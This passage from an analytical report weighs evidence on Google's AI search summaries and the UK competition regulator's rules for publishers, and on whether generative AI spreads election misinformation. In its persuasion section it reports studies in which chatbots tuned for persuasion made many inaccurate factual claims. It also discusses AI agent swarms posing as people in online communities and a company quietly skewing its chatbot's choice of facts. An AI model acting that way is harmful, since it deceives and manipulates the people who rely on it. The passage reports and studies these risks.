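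The 0.2% is an assumption, and at the low end the benefits would not cover the highest estimate of the costs. The CMA responds that the costs are an upper bound and that it left out benefits such as a better-informed public. The institute's forecast couldn't have filled this gap, because a 43% fall in search traffic would mean publishers have more to lose but wouldn't show how much of the loss an opt-out would prevent.

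The CMA also uses surveys, and its sources are not always better. It cites a McKinsey poll on how many consumers seek out AI-powered search. It also repeats a claim that AI Overviews cut the time people spend on a search by 15%. Google presented that figure at its own conference, but the CMA cites a training company's blog, which in turn cites the marketing firm HubSpot.

The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), still cites publishers' lack of choice, the lack of information about how Google uses their work, and poor attribution as concerns. Google must now let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without ranking them lower in ordinary results for doing so. After the consultation, the CMA extended this right to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Google must also credit publishers with clear links. The CMA gave Google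 nine months to comply, until early March 2027.

It is uncertain whether the rule will bring back any traffic. Impress and its partners object that if one publisher opts out, Google will summarise a competitor instead. The CMA comes close to agreeing when it reassures users that AI answers won't get much worse, because Google's index is so large that it can probably replace whatever publishers withdraw. If so, opting out gives a single publisher little bargaining power unless its reporting is hard to replace.

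Cousins also describes a European Commission investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content without paying fairly or giving them a real way to refuse, and a Brazilian investigation into whether this exploits a dominant position. In 2024, Brazil's competition authority had effectively shelved its earlier inquiry into Google's use of news for lack of evidence of anti-competitive conduct. A survey of executives wouldn't have changed that, because publishers' expected losses aren't evidence of what Google did. In cases like these, the institute's figures can help persuade officials that a market deserves attention, but proving a breach takes company records or experimental evidence that few outsiders can obtain.

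### Google's reply and Google's money

Google disputes the claims about lost traffic. When independent publishers complained to the European Commission in July 2025, a spokesperson said such claims were "often based on highly incomplete and skewed data", according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*. The spokesperson said sites gain and lose visits for many reasons, including the season, people's changing interests and routine search updates.

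This is a fair objection to reading Chartbeat's 33% as the effect of AI. It doesn't apply to Google's own experiment, because the season and the updates would affect searches with and without a summary equally.

Google's better argument is that people search more because they find AI Overviews helpful. An experiment that counts clicks per search could miss this. The CMA says that the trial leaves something out, but has redacted what it is. However, if summaries halved the clicks from each search, people would need to make twice as many of those searches for publishers to get as many clicks as before. The CMA also found that the click-through rate on links inside AI Overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025. This supports Google's case, although Pew's browsing records suggest that the rate was very low to begin with.

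Google could settle much of this by publishing the result of its trial. Even if it doesn't, publishers should soon have better data, because the CMA's rule requires Google to give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features.

Google also helps to pay for the research that publishers quote against it. The Google News Initiative, the only funder in the institute's top band, supports the Trends and Predictions report. The 2026 edition's most quoted findings are that Google is sending publishers far fewer readers and that publishers expect worse. This suggests the institute isn't going easy on a major funder, but the money could still have subtler effects, for instance on which questions researchers choose to ask.

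The executives who answered the survey also have interests, which are opposed to Google's. Many run companies that would gain if regulators made Google pay for news, so they have little reason to sound optimistic about search traffic in a report that regulators may read. Chartbeat's figures are less prone to this bias because they are counts of visits and don't depend on what Google or the executives say.

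## The case against alarm over AI misinformation, and its critics

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI misinformation go well beyond the evidence, at least for elections in democracies. In two surveys they quote, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 84% of the public in eight countries were concerned about people using AI to create fake content. Simon and Altay had already made a broader version of their argument with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023).

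Felix Simon co-wrote the institute's 2026 AI survey, but the argument he and Altay make is their own, not an official position of the institute. Their July 2025 post, *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, lists Simon under the Oxford Internet Institute, a separate Oxford department, and Altay under the University of Zurich. They wrote the 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, though the Reuters Institute published their summary of it, *Generative AI and elections*, with a subtitle telling readers to worry more about humans than AI systems. The Reuters Institute has also published an essay warning of "factslop" (from "slop", the common word for low-quality AI content) and another arguing that the changes AI brings might be good news.

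### More misinformation, same number of readers

The simplest fear is that people will see more misinformation because anyone can now produce false articles and posts at almost no cost. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it, and that people have limited attention. Misinformation was already cheap to make, and most of it goes unnoticed. They argue that extra supply would increase consumption only if people wanted more misinformation than was already available, and they see no sign of that.

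The evidence against alarm comes mainly from research on what people read online. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and many go looking for false content. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand matters more than access.

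The authors also estimate that for misinformation to gain on reliable news, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. This range makes sense if misinformation is between 1% and 5% of the news people consume. At 5%, reliable news is 19 times as common, so a 1% rise in reliable news adds as much reading as a 19% rise in misinformation. At 1%, reliable news is 99 times as common.

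This is a good argument against the idea that AI will drown out the truth for everyone, but it is weaker against harms within the small group that reads most of the misinformation. If misinformation goes from 1% of news to 2%, the average reader will hardly notice, but the people who seek it out may be reading twice as much. A few people who refuse a vaccine or threaten an election official can do a lot of damage.

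### Crude fakes are good enough

Simon and Altay accept that AI also makes fakes more realistic, and even assume that this helps people who spread misinformation more than it helps reliable publishers. But they doubt that misinformation succeeds because it is realistic. Photoshop has existed for decades, yet people who want to mislead still mostly use old photographs with false captions, slowed-down video or plain lies. These work because the audience already likes the story they support.

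Simon and Altay also point out that a poor-quality smartphone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. They cite an analysis by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of known uses of AI in elections around the world. About half weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

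Realistic fakes could still do harm by making people doubt things that are true. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay reply that politicians have always denied inconvenient evidence and that the audience's existing trust in them matters most. However, one small German experiment found that seeing deepfakes made people rate all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them which content was fake.

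Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries to show that people aren't gullible. It found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That makes this worry more serious, because a technology that gives people another reason to reject true news could make them worse informed even if they believe no fakes.

### What happened in the 2024 elections

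The best evidence for this argument came from the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay collected counts of how much misinformation was made with AI, and nearly all were low.

| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers had checked | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
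| United States | The News Literacy Project's examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. The best-known case is from Slovakia, where a fake recording of the pro-European candidate apparently discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 vote. The pro-Russian candidate won, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

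These counts are convincing about deepfakes, which people can often recognise, but less informative about text. A fact-checker who finds a false claim in a social media post usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so the true shares may be higher. The counts also don't measure how AI content affected the people who saw it.

Simon and Altay argue that a large effect on an election would have shown up, for instance as a gap between the polls and the results. That seems right, but a random-sample poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it wouldn't reveal a one-point shift, which can decide a close election. Simon and Altay accept that their evidence doesn't exclude subtler influence.

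Some critics thought the relief came too early. In mid-2024, Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned of a "false sense of security". Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but write that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Both pieces question how far one year of elections, with that year's AI, can predict later ones, without disputing the counts.

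Simon and Altay also conclude that politicians who lie and break norms mattered much more than AI. This is plausible, but nobody measured the two effects on the same scale. The claim relies mostly on the low counts of AI content and on the judgement of observers such as the BBC's Marianna Spring, who called the warnings about AI a distraction from the problems caused by algorithms and familiar misinformation tactics. It also fits awkwardly with their argument elsewhere in the paper that voters follow their party's leaders only within limits. Their conclusion is stronger for things politicians can do without persuading anyone, such as purging voter rolls or intimidating election officials.

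### Personalised messages and long conversations

Some people also fear that AI will use personal data to tailor messages to each voter. Simon and Altay start from the poor record of political persuasion in general. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

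Early tests of AI had similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but that those tailored using data about each reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage from either tailoring a message or letting people interact with the AI.

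*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, has since confirmed part of this and overturned another part. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between people the AI tried to persuade and a control group.

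Personalisation added only 0.43 points to a typical effect of 8.5 points, or about 5% more persuasion, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Simon and Altay were therefore largely right about personalisation, although it does have a small effect, whereas the smaller studies had seemed to suggest it had none.

Conversation mattered much more. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. With GPT-4.5, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a message. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned only in a footnote that chatbots might build relationships with people and then misinform them, and they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". By 2025, Simon and Altay had devoted a section to relationships with AI.

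Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was most persuasive when it filled its answers with factual claims. They estimate that an AI using the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more convincing. But people could still come away from these conversations with more false beliefs, as writers on epistemic risk fear.

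A study in Nature that month tested persuasion about candidates. As Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe it, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots moved support by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. In Canada and Poland, where the researchers tested about 1,500 and 2,100 people, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*

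The smaller American effect fits the idea that people are hard to persuade about candidates they already know well. The results from Canada and Poland are harder to reconcile with Simon and Altay's expectation that political messages will have only small effects.

Both experiments paid or recruited people to have the conversation, so they leave the problem of reaching voters unsolved. The average effect on an electorate is roughly

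average shift = share of voters reached × shift per person reached

Even if each conversation shifted a person's opinion by 15.9 points, a campaign would have to get about 6% of all voters to discuss politics with its chatbot to move average opinion by one point. In the Science study, these conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call getting people to take part a critical bottleneck, since few may choose to argue about politics with an AI when they aren't paid to. The one-point change is also on an opinion scale, so it doesn't equal a one-point shift in votes.

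The bottleneck is much less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use. Simon and Altay think AI companies are unlikely to let campaigns use their systems this way. They can't rule out a company doing it for its own political reasons, but expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be noticed and cause a backlash. That may be too optimistic. Small changes in how a chatbot selects facts would be hard for any one user to notice, and independent researchers have little access to the companies' data, as Simon and Altay themselves complain.

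In the Science study, researchers on AI risk also draw on the sceptics' work. Five of the study's ten authors are affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangers from advanced AI. The study cites both *Misinformation reloaded?* and *Don't Panic (Yet)* as examples of the view that concerns about personalised persuasion are overblown, then uses its results to show where that view is correct.

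### Influence campaigns and swarms

Some evidence comes from real propaganda campaigns rather than laboratory experiments. After OpenAI had disrupted several operations that used its tools, its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. All of the operations had mixed AI content with other material. Nimmo could see what the operators were doing, and his point about distribution is close to the sceptics' point about attention.

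The people behind a more recent campaign worked harder to look credible. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a Russian operation whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences. But Simon and Altay had written that AI can hardly make a source look more trustworthy, and the operators were using ChatGPT to try to build a source that looked trustworthy.

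OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, and the most successful ones may have gone undetected. It also has a commercial interest in saying that misuse of its products achieved little.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that the next campaigns could look quite different, with large groups of AI agents working together and imitating how people behave in online communities. *Science* published the paper in 2026. Its co-authors include Rand, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Gary Marcus, whom Simon, Altay and Mercier had cited in 2023 as among those worried about the quantity of misinformation.

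Swarms would challenge the sceptics' argument about demand, because people judge a claim partly by whether others around them seem to believe it. A few dozen accounts that have chatted in a gardening group for months might look like neighbours changing their minds, which would be harder to ignore than a thousand identical comments. If that worked, operators could create demand for a false story as well as supplying it. This is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that the impact of swarms isn't predetermined, and the operations OpenAI has described don't show that the tactic works.

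It is also uncertain where the danger would be greatest. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that they can't rule out larger harms elsewhere. In October 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and another group of researchers extended the warning to African countries in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

### When people ask the chatbot themselves

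The argument about demand assumes that people who consume misinformation mostly want it. But someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close wants the right answer and may still get a wrong one. Simon, Altay and Mercier set this problem aside in 2023 because AI tools were changing so quickly. They expected some people to be misled but saw no clear way for such mistakes to become a significant risk to society.

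Simon and Altay return to the subject in 2025, citing a February 2024 test by Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in which five AI models often gave inaccurate answers about the US election. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen found somewhat better results for the UK election that year. Simon and Altay argue that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and that people are used to weighing what they hear. They add that companies can link to sources or refuse to answer certain questions.

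The institute's own surveys make this reply less reassuring. Around three quarters of people who ask AI factual questions trust the answers, and the browsing records discussed earlier suggest that very few people follow the links in Google's summaries. A popular chatbot can also give the same wrong answer to millions of people, far more than a mistaken friend could mislead. How much this matters depends on how often the answers are wrong, and a test from early 2024 is a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The subject has become more urgent for people who work on elections. In *How AI is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview about a Brennan Center brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation, Hendrix (2026) notes that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections.

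One argument against alarm in 2025 was that few people used AI for news. Simon and Altay argued that people were unlikely to trust AI yet as they trust experts, since only 27% trusted it for news and information about politics and only 7% used it for that. They also cited the institute's 2024 survey, in which 24% had used AI to get information and 5% to get the latest news. Those must be the shares who had ever done so, because the survey's weekly figures were much lower.

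News coverage of the 2024 survey often presented it as proof that AI was much hyped but little used. That description was fair for 2024, but the survey measured use at one moment and was no reason to expect use to stay low. Weekly use has since nearly tripled. The description is still more accurate for news, which fewer than one in ten people get from AI in a given week.

Simon and Altay expected the 2024 figures to change. They wrote that use would very likely grow, and that AI would probably earn more trust as it became more accurate. Their case was therefore partly a judgement about timing, as the "(Yet)" in their title suggests. The growing use of AI for information has weakened their reassurance about persuasion and wrong answers, but not their points about attention and the appeal of crude fakes, which don't depend on how many people use chatbots.
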